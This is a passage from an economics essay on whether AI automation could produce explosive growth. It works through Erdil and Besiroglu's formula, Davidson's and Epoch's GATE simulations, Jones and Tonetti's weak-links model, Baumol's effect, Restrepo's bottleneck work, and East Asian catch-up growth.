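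In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million machine workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. If the number grew from Trammell and Korinek's figure of 10 million in early 2026, doubled every ten months, and all the chips served the American economy, there would be nine machine workers per American worker after about six years and ninety after almost nine. Physical tasks would also need robots. So even if capable software arrived tomorrow, building the machines for a fiftyfold increase would probably take most of a decade.

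Erdil and Besiroglu's second reservation is about f, which they interpret as the share of tasks for which an AI system as good as a person would cost at least as much as the person. Their argument doesn't show that this share should be below 25 percent. At 25 percent, the gain with σ at 0.5 is 16-fold instead of 100-fold.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

Their third reservation is that the increase could take so long that growth is never explosive. The table shows the average yearly growth implied by three of the gains from automating 90 percent of tasks: the tenfold and 100-fold gains at a σ of 0.5, and the 27-fold gain at a σ of 0.3.

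| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 26% a year | 8.0% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 27-fold | 39% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 17% | 4.7% |

These rates are in addition to the growth that would have happened anyway. A 100-fold gain averages at least 30 percent a year only if it takes less than about eighteen years, and a tenfold gain only if it takes less than about nine. Spread over a century, even a 100-fold gain averages about 4.7 percent a year, a rate that several countries have sustained for decades.

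Past technologies took long enough to put most of these gains in the middle column. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. Factories had been built around a central shaft that drove all the machines, and managers had to reorganise the factories before each machine could have its own motor. Over thirty years, a 100-fold gain would mean growth of about 17 percent a year, which is more than eight times the usual rate but not explosive.

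Peak growth would be higher than these averages, because the gain is unlikely to arrive evenly. A surge might include some years of explosive growth even if it averages well below 30 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as the weakest of their three arguments for explosive growth and advise against relying on it where the other two fail. It is useful because it applies even if people keep doing some essential tasks forever. Their assessment seems fair, since the argument shows that a large gain from 90 percent automation is quite likely but can't show how fast it would come.

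### Simulations with a ceiling on automation

Estimating the timing requires modeling the pace of automation. In 2023 Davidson published a model in which larger training runs, the computations that produce new AI systems, enable AI to do more tasks. The extra output pays for even larger runs, until machines do every task. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, from the same year, describes what happens in this model if automation stops permanently at some ceiling, for instance because of regulation or because customers prefer to deal with people.

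The table gives the simulation results for growth in world output, except in the last column, which shows for comparison the largest gain that Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows at a σ of 0.5.

| Automation ceiling | Peak growth | Growth of 10% or more | Largest gain by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% a year | never | 1.6-fold |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 2.8-fold |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 6.3-fold |
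| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 25-fold |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 100-fold |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 400-fold |
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 on | no limit |

With a ceiling of 80 percent, growth peaks at 44 percent and stays in double digits for about fourteen years. A 25-fold gain over fourteen years would be 26 percent a year, so the surge is roughly as large as the formula implies. Raising the ceiling prolongs the surge more than it raises the peak. Going from 80 to 95 percent adds 27 percentage points to peak growth but more than triples the years of double-digit growth. After the surge, the economy can grow only as fast as the task that improves most slowly.

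A second set of simulations has no ceiling but makes some tasks much harder to automate than others. If 30 percent of tasks require a million times more computation than the rest, growth peaks at 35 percent a year, and machines take over the last task twelve years after growth first reaches double digits. In some of these runs, growth peaks before automation is complete.

The calendar dates are only of historical interest, since they depend on how people in 2023 expected AI to develop. The growth rates are also imprecise. Peak growth without any obstacle is 85 percent in the first set of simulations and 109 percent in the second, although both are meant to show the model without the added restrictions. The comparison between ceilings is more informative because it holds everything else constant. In this model, growth reaches double digits only once machines do somewhere between 20 and 40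 percent of tasks.

### The GATE model

The research institute Epoch AI built a more detailed model two years later. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three parts. The first calculates how much effective computing power a given investment buys, counting improvements in chips and software. The second converts computing power into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available for them. The third calculates total output, part of which people reinvest in AI. The model includes the cost of expanding production quickly, but no technical progress outside AI.

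*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to limit growth more.

The formula makes the result less surprising. GATE sets ρ at −0.65, which means a σ of about 0.6. At that value, unlimited machine work on 30 percent of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20 percent a year produces the same increase in five years. So 30 percent automation can support 20 percent growth for only about five years unless machines take over more tasks in the meantime, as they quickly do in GATE.

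The speed comes mainly from investment. In the model, a benevolent planner who knows how AI will develop chooses investment to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The world's workers earn around 50 trillion dollars a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth a great deal. The planner therefore spends 25 trillion dollars on AI in 2025, which is about a quarter of world output and fifty times the 500 billion dollars that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate, their data-centre project. The gain is also fast because people can build more digital workers as fast as they can pay for them, whereas the human workforce grows slowly.

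Potlogea and Ho's standard simulation has the economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. To find out what might slow growth in the model, they made three changes: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and so do less of it, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI don't move to other tasks.

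When AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, growth with all three changes is 12 percent a year, about the highest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation. The formulas suggest that keeping displaced workers idle accounts for a good part of the difference. At 40 percent automation and GATE's value of σ, keeping them idle lowers the largest possible gain from 3.7-fold to 2.2-fold.

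But the first two changes reduce the model's AI investment in 2025 only from 24 to 15 percent of world output, still many times what investors spent. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain this gap. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see, such as leaving out robots and the time firms need to adopt new technology. They also take seriously the possibility that the world invests too little in AI.

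GATE is therefore more useful for judging how fast output could grow if people put a large part of the world's resources into automation than for predicting whether they will. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs a similar share of tasks, about 30 percent, but it raises productivity on them by 123 percent rather than doing unlimited work. The capital stock grows only as far as higher returns attract more saving. Growth still reaches 15 percent a year in 2030. Two different models produce double-digit growth with people still doing most tasks, but only if automation goes from almost nothing to 30 percent of tasks within a few years.

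## How the tasks left to people limit growth

When machines stop taking over new tasks, growth falls towards the rate at which people get better at the work they still do. How soon this happens depends on the share of income that society spends on that work, which tends to rise over time.

### Baumol's effect

The economist William Baumol explained this drift in the 1960s with the example of live music. A string quartet takes four musicians about as long to play as it did two hundred years ago, while factory workers have become many times more productive. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people go to almost as many concerts as before, they spend a growing share of their money on them. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

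The tasks left to people slow growth because an economy's productivity growth is the average of the growth in its parts, weighted by spending. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks where productivity rises by 5 percent a year, and half on tasks where it rises by 1 percent. If workers can move freely between the two groups, the ratio of fast-task to slow-task spending changes by 4 × (σ − 1) percent a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the groups. The table shows overall growth for different values of σ.

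| Years | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% a year | 3.0% a year | 3.0% a year | 3.0% a year |
| 50 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

Productivity in the fast tasks rises by 5 percent every year in all four columns, but when σ is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their income on those tasks.

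American data show a similar trend. According to Jones and Tonetti, people did 67 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and received 65 percent of the income. By 2023 they did 19 percent of the tasks but still received 58 percent of the income. Workers can benefit from this. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but as Jones points out, there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster scan reading makes the rest more valuable.

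American growth held up over those seven decades despite this drift in spending. Aghion and colleagues asked how growth and capital's share of income could stay so constant through a long period of automation. In their model, bottlenecks (their term for weak links) limit growth, and continued automation keeps removing them. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, workers concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. Once automation is well advanced, output per worker grows at a rate of x/(1 − σ). With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 percent a year.

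The share of income that goes to machines falls when improvements make their existing tasks cheaper and rises each time another task is automated. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu with showing in 2024 that these two effects can balance and produce steady growth long before automation is complete. If machines keep improving but stop taking over new tasks, the effects no longer balance and growth fades.

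### How much past growth depended on new automation

Jones and Tonetti measure these forces with a simple equation:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is the number of percentage points a year by which they improve faster than people. The baseline combines people's own improvement with every other source of productivity growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was −0.1 percent a year, machines' share of income averaged 0.35, and their lead was 3.6 points. Productivity therefore grew about 1.2 percent a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6), and nearly all of that growth came from machines.

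This explains their estimate that growth would have been 87 percent lower if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In that case, machines would have improved just as fast, but their share of income would have dropped almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent. For farming, the estimated loss since 1950 is only 28 percent, partly because machines, land and other capital earn a large share of farm income.

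Continued automation also hides some of the improvement in machines. On the conventional measure, the productivity of capital in private business fell by 1.0 percent a year as firms spread their capital over more tasks, leaving less for each.

Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources, to find out which tasks firms had automated. They had considered hiring research assistants, but would have had to keep many people's judgements consistent. The tool first listed at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. Averaging these estimates gave an automation rate of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks per year.

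Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their estimate of the machines' lead is sensitive to it. If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower bound on that lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Changing σ matters less, since the lead is 2.2 points at a σ of 0.1 and 6.2 points at 0.5. The estimates also assume that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are hard for them.

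The figures, if roughly right, can also be used to estimate how quickly a surge could fade. Suppose all new automation stopped today, machines kept their lead of 3.6 points, the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, and people went on investing 20 percent of output. With σ at 0.3, machines' share of income would drop from 42 percent to about 16 percent in ten years and 5 percent in twenty. Their lead would then add 0.6 points a year to productivity growth after ten years and 0.2 after twenty, compared with 1.5 today. With σ at 0.5, the share would still be about 29 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. During a real surge, machines would improve faster than this, so their share would fall faster once automation stopped.

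### Three endings that look alike for 75 years

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, people spend a fixed share of output on research, and new ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research, so automation gradually speeds up.

They consider two cases. In one, which Jones calls "Continuing the Past", machines keep the lead they have had in private business as a whole. In the other, "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points a year.

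The results for the slower case have changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers would change, and described their use of ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate as the weak link in their results. The table shows how far output per person rises above its old trend. The 2080 figure in the first row comes from Jones's February slides, and the last row comes from his May slides.

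| Version | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2026 | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 38% |

In the May version, growth rises from 2.0 percent a year in 2020 to only about 3 percent in 2080. The revisions make little difference over the next twenty years, since output is about 4 percent above trend in 2040 in every version.

After that, the outcome depends on what happens to the hardest tasks. Nobody knows whether machines will eventually do all of them, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. The table gives the long-run results from the March draft.

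| Tasks left to people | Machines' share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes, with infinite income at a finite date |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays at about 36% | 19% a year |
| 3% forever | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year |

The last row shows Baumol's effect in full. Machines do 97 percent of the tasks almost for free, nearly all spending goes on the other 3 percent, and the economy grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

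Although these endings are very different, the paths towards them are indistinguishable for 75 years. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that infinite income takes about two centuries even with full automation. The summary also concludes that people may have time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI before growth explodes.

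The paths look alike for so long because their endings differ only in the last few tasks, which automation takes a long time to reach. People now do about 19 percent of tasks. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, it would take almost 110 years for that share to fall to 3 percent. The simulation reaches 3 percent sooner because automation speeds up. If machines took over 10 percent of the remainder each year, it would take about eighteen years, so the 75 years depend entirely on the pace of automation.

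The middle ending is also fragile. Let Φ be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output, and with it spending on research and machines, rises by 1 percent. If the population grows at rate n, output per person grows in the long run at

Φ n/(1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, which gives the 19 percent in the table. With Φ at 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and with Φ at 1 or more, growth explodes. If the automation rate were half their estimate, Φ would be roughly 0.57 and long-run growth 1.3 percent. Whether the model gives ordinary growth or a growth explosion therefore depends on an uncertain measurement made by a chatbot.

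In the "Moore's Law Everywhere" case, Φ is about 2, so growth explodes unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the May version, growth is 7.3 percent a year in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when output per person is 3.2 times its old trend. In the March draft, where growth is somewhat slower, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, so even in this case weak links delay the explosion by about forty years. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the actual American trend, so its dates are not forecasts.

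Later drafts of the paper treat tasks as even harder to substitute for one another, with a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). When tasks are this complementary, a fall in productivity in some of them lowers output far more than a similar rise increases it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports the paper's results for a group of tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. If productivity in those tasks rises tenfold, output grows by less than 1 percent, but if it falls tenfold, output immediately drops by 68 percent.

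Neely's example of such a failure is the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft. It broke down on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026 and delayed more than 1,000 flights. Jones concludes that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits. How long the damage lasts depends on how easily other people and machines can take over the failed tasks. If they could move freely to those tasks, the 68 percent loss would shrink to about 6 percent.

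### Will automation keep its historical pace?

Most critics of these simulations object to the pace of automation. A Bayesian Investor post predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. The post attributes nearly all of this difference to the year when robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which it puts around 2030. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for general-purpose AI to have affected them much.

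In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) doubts that the model's parameters will stay fixed. For example, AI may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier results, so that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than in the past.

The evidence is mixed on whether automation is already speeding up. In private business overall, the automation rate has slowed slightly since 2000. In software it has risen substantially, and machines have been taking over around 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If software is an early sign of what AI will do elsewhere, the slower simulation understates the pace of automation. But programmers work entirely on computers and can test results quickly, unlike electricians and carers.

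A related objection is that general AI could remove many weak links at once. Past machines mostly did one kind of work, so a better loom did not help automate bookkeeping. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, who could do tasks that people do now and whose number would grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti already count AI as capital, so calling it digital workers would change little by itself. The addition would matter if digital workers became good at almost everything at about the same time, because there would no longer be many human tasks left to hold back growth.

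*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data from one task can help machines learn another. Data make machines better at the tasks they already do, allow them to take over new ones, and don't wear out. Growth then explodes at a finite date, even if tasks are strongly complementary and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. But where data from one part of the economy are of little use in the rest, machines may automate that part quickly while people continue to do most of the work elsewhere. Growth therefore depends on whether the skills machines learn on common tasks carry over to the last and most unusual ones.

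Companies would also have a growing incentive to work on those last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks at once. Coey expects firms would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks. Baumol's effect makes this likely, because the fewer tasks people keep, the larger each one's share of the economy's income. On the 2023 figures, the average human task accounts for about six times as large a share of income as the average automated one. This targeting of research is probably the most important thing missing from the simulations. A large reward doesn't guarantee quick success, though. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

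Some critics also object that the model has a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti reply that when tasks are complements, a new task could easily reduce output, because it would be one more weak link. They treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which people invent new goods, and it gave many of the same predictions.

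That reply is reasonable, but it also suggests that some weak links may disappear sooner than expected. Email replaced much of the post without any robot learning to deliver letters. Similarly, builders might one day fit new wiring in factory-made panels, so no machine would have to learn to rewire an old house as an electrician does.

Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect the actual transition to be a mixture of them. In the journal version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that slowing the transformation does not eliminate it, and that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. (Jones has worked at Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company approached him only after he had finished the article.) In his May slides, he adds that changes can be just as large in the end if they take thirty years instead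 of five.

The simulations are weak evidence about how fast automation will happen. Someone who expects capable, cheap robots by 2030 could accept every equation in the model and still predict explosive growth in the 2030s.

### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

All tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model share one σ below 1, so any task that people keep is a weak link by assumption. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), drops this assumption and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand or improve for output to keep growing. If the amount of it stayed the same while everything else grew without limit, total output would level off. Supplementary work adds to output, but output would keep growing even if the amount of this work stayed the same.

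Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows at the pace of computing power. People still earn wages, but wages shrink toward zero as a share of total income. So people could keep many jobs permanently without slowing growth. Bayesian Investor similarly concedes that dementia care and sport might stay human but denies that they are needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire".

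In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) answer that it probably won't. Separately, Imas expects demand to shift towards goods that people value because a person made them. Machines can't take over this work by getting better at it, since the customer is paying for the human involvement. If people spend a larger share of their income on such goods as they get richer, Baumol's effect returns even in an economy where machines could do everything. Jones also thinks that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people.

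Suppose that live theatre takes 1 percent of spending, that the number of performances never changes, and that output of everything else grows by 10 percent a year. Total growth is then 10 percent multiplied by the share of spending on everything else, or 9.9 percent. If people respond to higher ticket prices by watching films at home instead, theatre's share shrinks and growth approaches 10 percent, as Restrepo's argument implies. If they keep going despite the higher prices, theatre's share rises, and growth would fall to 5 percent by the time theatre took half of all spending.

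Even in the second case, if σ is 0.5, theatre would account for half of spending only after the output of everything else had risen 99-fold, which would take 48 years at 10 percent growth. If work that only people can do took 10 percent of spending at the start, it would reach half after a ninefold rise, which would take 23 years at the same growth rate. So even if Imas is right about what people will eventually want, growth could still be very fast for decades first.

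The history of theatre supports Restrepo more than Imas. Film and television drew away most of the audience, although many people would say nothing replaces a live performance. Viewers still want human actors, but one recorded performance can reach millions of people, so a taste for human work doesn't necessarily make that work scarce. The taste limits growth only if people want someone to be physically present or to give them individual attention.

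A nurse hands out medicines, lifts patients, watches for signs of trouble and sits with frightened people. Machines may eventually do most of this, but Jones and Tonetti list helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night as a task that people may keep doing for decades. Many patients would probably want a human nurse even if a robot were equally competent.

A job that is a bottleneck can become supplementary, in Restrepo's sense, as other work is automated. While people do most of the work, for example, nursing helps keep the workforce healthy, and an economy with too few nurses produces less of everything. If machines ran the factories, power stations and laboratories, those would produce just as much whether or not patients had good nurses. Nursing would then be supplementary, even though it would matter as much as ever to patients.

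Demand for nursing is still more likely than demand for theatre to grow as Imas expects. Health care has taken a rising share of American spending for decades as people became richer and older, and a recording cannot replace a nurse. People who lost other jobs to machines could become nurses, which would allow more care until no more people were willing to do the work.

A preference for human workers would slow growth in a different way from a bottleneck in production. A shortage of electricians could stop people from building power stations and data centres, so machines would multiply more slowly. If people preferred human nurses and actors, the main effect would be on what they bought with their income. If nine tenths of a country's spending went on these services, and their output did not grow, GDP would rise by only about 1 percent a year while the output of electricity, chips and robots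 grew by 10 percent.

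## Catch-up growth and its S-shaped path

Several poor countries have grown at 7 to 10 percent a year for decades and then slowed. This is catch-up growth, the extra growth of an economy while it closes the gap between its actual income and the income it could attain with existing technology. It resembles the climb to a higher growth path in the Solow model, except that the country is short of technology as well as capital. A growth surge from automation could follow a similar course if new machines raised attainable income and the economy took years to reach it.

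### How technology spreads

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier, while less educated farmers prudently waited until others had succeeded. Nelson and Phelps therefore distinguished technology in practice, A, from the theoretical level, T, which an economy would reach if every useful technique spread instantly.

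The simplest assumption is that practice trails theory by a fixed number of years. Nelson and Phelps tried this but found it unreasonable, because the delay would then be the same however profitable the unused techniques were. They preferred an equation in which the economy closes a fixed fraction c of the gap each year:

dA/dt = c (T − A)

More education means a higher c. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c(T/A − 1). If c is 2 percent and T is ten times A, technology in practice improves by 18 percent a year. When T is only twice A, it improves by 2 percent. If T itself grows at 2 percent, the economy settles at that ratio and never closes the gap, because new techniques keep appearing while firms are still adopting older ones.

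Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied this idea to countries and compared it with a logistic alternative. Let B be a country's productivity as a fraction of the leading country's, and g the productivity growth it achieves through its own inventions. The two forms are

Nelson–Phelps: growth = g + c (1/B − 1)

Logistic: growth = g + c (1 − B)

In the table, c is 2 percent in the Nelson–Phelps form and 8 percent in the logistic form, so that both give the same growth rate when the follower is at a quarter of the leader's level. All the growth shown is catch-up, on the assumption that the follower's own inventions would be enough to keep pace with the leader.

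| Follower's level relative to leader | Extra growth, Nelson–Phelps | Extra growth, logistic | Points gained on leader per year, Nelson–Phelps | Points gained per year, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% a year | 7.6% a year | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 18% | 7.2% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 6% | 6% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 0.7% | 2% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

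Only the logistic form produces an S-curve, in which the follower gains on the leader slowly at first, fastest when it is halfway there, and slowly again near the end. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that countries far behind the leader gain slowly because technology designed for rich economies may not suit them. The S appears only when the ratio of follower to leader is plotted on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale neither form gives an S, because in both the ratio's growth rate is highest at the start and falls from then on.

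In the Nelson–Phelps form, a country that invents less than the leader ends up growing as fast as the leader, but at a lower level, because it has more to copy the further behind it falls. In the logistic form, copying never adds more than c to growth, so such a country keeps falling further behind if c + g is less than the leader's growth rate.

Benhabib and Spiegel fitted an equation that allows for both forms to data from 84 countries for 1960 to 1995, and the results favoured the logistic form. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of these fell further behind over the next 35 years. The threshold was estimated from the same 35 years, so this is weaker evidence for it than an independent test would be. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal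 and Niger were still below it.

### Japan, South Korea and China

The best-known cases of catch-up growth are in East Asia. The table gives approximate average growth in total GDP, from national accounts. China's column begins after its 1978 economic reforms.

| Decade | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 10% a year | 9% a year | – |
| 1970s | 5% | 10% | – |
| 1980s | 4% | 9% | 10% a year |
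| 1990s | 1–2% | 7% | 10% |
| 2000s | 0–1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2010s | 1% | 3% | 8% |

According to Macmillan's *East Asia's Miracle*, South Korea's income per person grew by about 7 percent a year for more than 30 years, enough to multiply it almost eightfold. China's growth has slowed more recently. In *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?*, the economist Branko Milanovic puts its growth per person at slightly below 5 percent over the past three years, compared with about 7 percent a decade earlier and 10 percent a decade before that.

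*The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) compares Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan, starting from the year each reached Japan's 1950 income of about 3,100 dollars per person. South Korea reached that level in 1972 and China in 1995. From those starting points, the four growth paths look much alike, with South Korea somewhat ahead. China's income per person rose from 2.6 percent of the American level in 1978 to 30 percent in 2023.

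Any catch-up model predicts part of the slowdown, since there is less left to copy. A World Economic Forum article (2016) called the slowdown inevitable and added two other causes. The working-age population had stopped growing, and workers were moving into services, where output per worker had grown by 1.3 percent a year from 1981 to 2010, compared with 15.1 percent in manufacturing. The move into services is the Baumol effect again. The article forecast growth of 5 to 6 percent for the following decade, which was about right.

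It is less clear how much of the fast growth came from technology. *Economic Growth in East Asia* cites Kim and Lau's estimates that capital accounted for 67 percent of South Korea's growth from 1960 to 1990 and technical progress for only 14 percent. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute 80 percent of China's growth per person to productivity. Some of this difference may come from accounting, because better technology makes more investment worthwhile, and economists can credit the resulting growth to either capital or technology.

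King and Rebelo objected that growth from capital accumulation alone implies implausibly high returns, about 500 percent a year for a country as poor as China was in 1978. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues show that this problem disappears if productivity catches up gradually. Additional machines are not very profitable until the country has learned to use them, so investment and returns stay close to those in the data.

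Catch-up also tends to stop before the gap is closed. Productivity in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan averages only about 70 percent of the American level and has hardly gained on it for two decades. China's productivity was 44 percent of the American level in 2023. If its catch-up now stalls as its neighbours' did, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues project that Chinese income per person will be 38 percent of the American level in 2100. If China instead closes the gap as fast as its neighbours did when they were at its present level, they project 75 percent. The forecast therefore depends most on which period of its neighbours' growth China is assumed to repeat.

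Catch-up growth can speed up before it slows down, whereas in both diffusion equations it is fastest at the start. Milanovic plotted about 11,000 yearly growth rates from 187 countries against income. On average, growth rises from near zero in the poorest countries to almost 2.5 percent at about 10,000 dollars per person, then falls to 1.5 percent above 50,000 dollars. Growth in Japan and China follows the same pattern but peaks much higher. This is probably because c isn't constant. Countries have to educate people, build roads and change policies before they can copy much, so growth speeds up before the shrinking gap slows it down.

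### Can the leading economy catch up?

China, Japan and South Korea grew this fast while catching up with richer societies, as Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, and similar growth in the richest economies would be new. But Nelson and Phelps's equation can apply even when there is no richer country to copy. The gap they had in mind is between what an economy does and what it could do with existing knowledge, and a leading economy can have one too.

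Suppose new machines suddenly raise attainable output to ten times today's level, and the economy closes 2 percent of the remaining gap each year. Growth jumps to 18 percent and then falls steadily. After 29 years, output has risen fivefold and growth is down to 2 percent, with just over half of the gain still to come. If attainable output stops rising, this is a level effect, which means that output ends up permanently higher but its long-run growth rate does not.

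The analogy seems sound about how such growth ends, but it is a much weaker guide to speed. Growth from automation could be slower than catch-up growth because a follower can see which technologies work, buy machinery abroad and sell to rich customers. The leading economy has to work out how to reorganise its firms around the machines, and has to produce most of the machines itself. But growth could also be faster, because a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it, whereas South Korea had to educate a generation of workers.

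The bigger difference is that attainable output may rise while the economy is catching up to it. Chinese factories had little effect on how fast the American frontier advanced in the 1980s. If machines in the leading economy also do research, they raise attainable output, and the gap between actual and attainable output could widen even as firms work quickly to close it. Growth would then last longer than in East Asia and might accelerate.

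The size of the gap is also hard to know. Harford notes that an economist in the late 1960s could have predicted that growth would double, citing rising education, a growing number of potential inventors and computers that helped design better computers. Growth in the United States slumped instead. Economists could estimate Japan's distance from the frontier in 1950 by comparing it with the United States, but they have no more advanced economy to compare with the leading one.

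### Why automation may follow an S-curve

A gap that opens overnight makes growth highest on the first day, which is not how new technology usually arrives. In a model by Latham-Proença, machines get cheaper gradually, and firms hand over each task when a machine becomes the less expensive way to do it. The cost of doing task i with a machine in year t is

machine cost = ω × κ(i) × e^(−λt)

Here κ measures how hard the task is to automate, λ is the yearly rate at which machine costs fall, and ω covers anything that makes machines costlier in a particular country, such as high interest rates or unreliable electricity. As machine costs fall exponentially, the threshold for automation moves from the easiest tasks to the hardest.

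The S-shape comes from how difficulty varies across tasks. Latham-Proença assumes that, on a logarithmic scale, a few tasks are very easy to automate, a few are very hard, and most lie in between. Suppose that machine costs halve every three years and that a task at the 95th percentile of difficulty costs 32 times as much to automate as one at the 5th. Costs must then halve five times, which takes 15 years, for automation to go from 5 to 95 percent of tasks. These halvings bring roughly 10, 21, 29, 21 and 10 percent of tasks within reach, so automation is fastest in the middle even though costs fall at a constant rate.

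The length of the wave therefore depends on both numbers. If costs halved every eighteen months, automating the same tasks would take seven and a half years. If costs halved every three years but the hard tasks cost about a thousand times as much to automate as the easy ones, which is ten doublings, the wave would take 30 years.

Latham-Proença doesn't estimate how difficulty varies across tasks, which nobody has measured. He uses falling costs to justify the S-shape and assumes a takeoff length, the number of years the main wave of automation takes. His central value is 15 years, with a range of 5 to 30. He expects AI research and software-heavy industries to change within a few years, and allows roughly another decade for power stations, factories, logistics, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

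A smooth S-curve is plausible but far from certain. If software took over most desk work early and robots became cheap only much later, automation would come in two waves with a lull between them. The S-curve also doesn't determine where automation stops, which is a separate assumption in the model.

### An S-curve in output or in automation

The S-curve for output on a logarithmic scale is easy to confuse with the S-curve for the share of tasks that machines perform, but the two imply very different growth.

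If the logarithm of output follows an S-curve, growth rises and then falls, because the growth rate is the slope of the curve. A tenfold gain over 20 years averages about 12 percent a year. With a logistic curve cut off at both ends to fit into 20 years, growth starts at 3.5 percent, peaks near 21 percent in the tenth year and is back at 3.5 percent in the twentieth. The extra growth then ends, so it is transitional.

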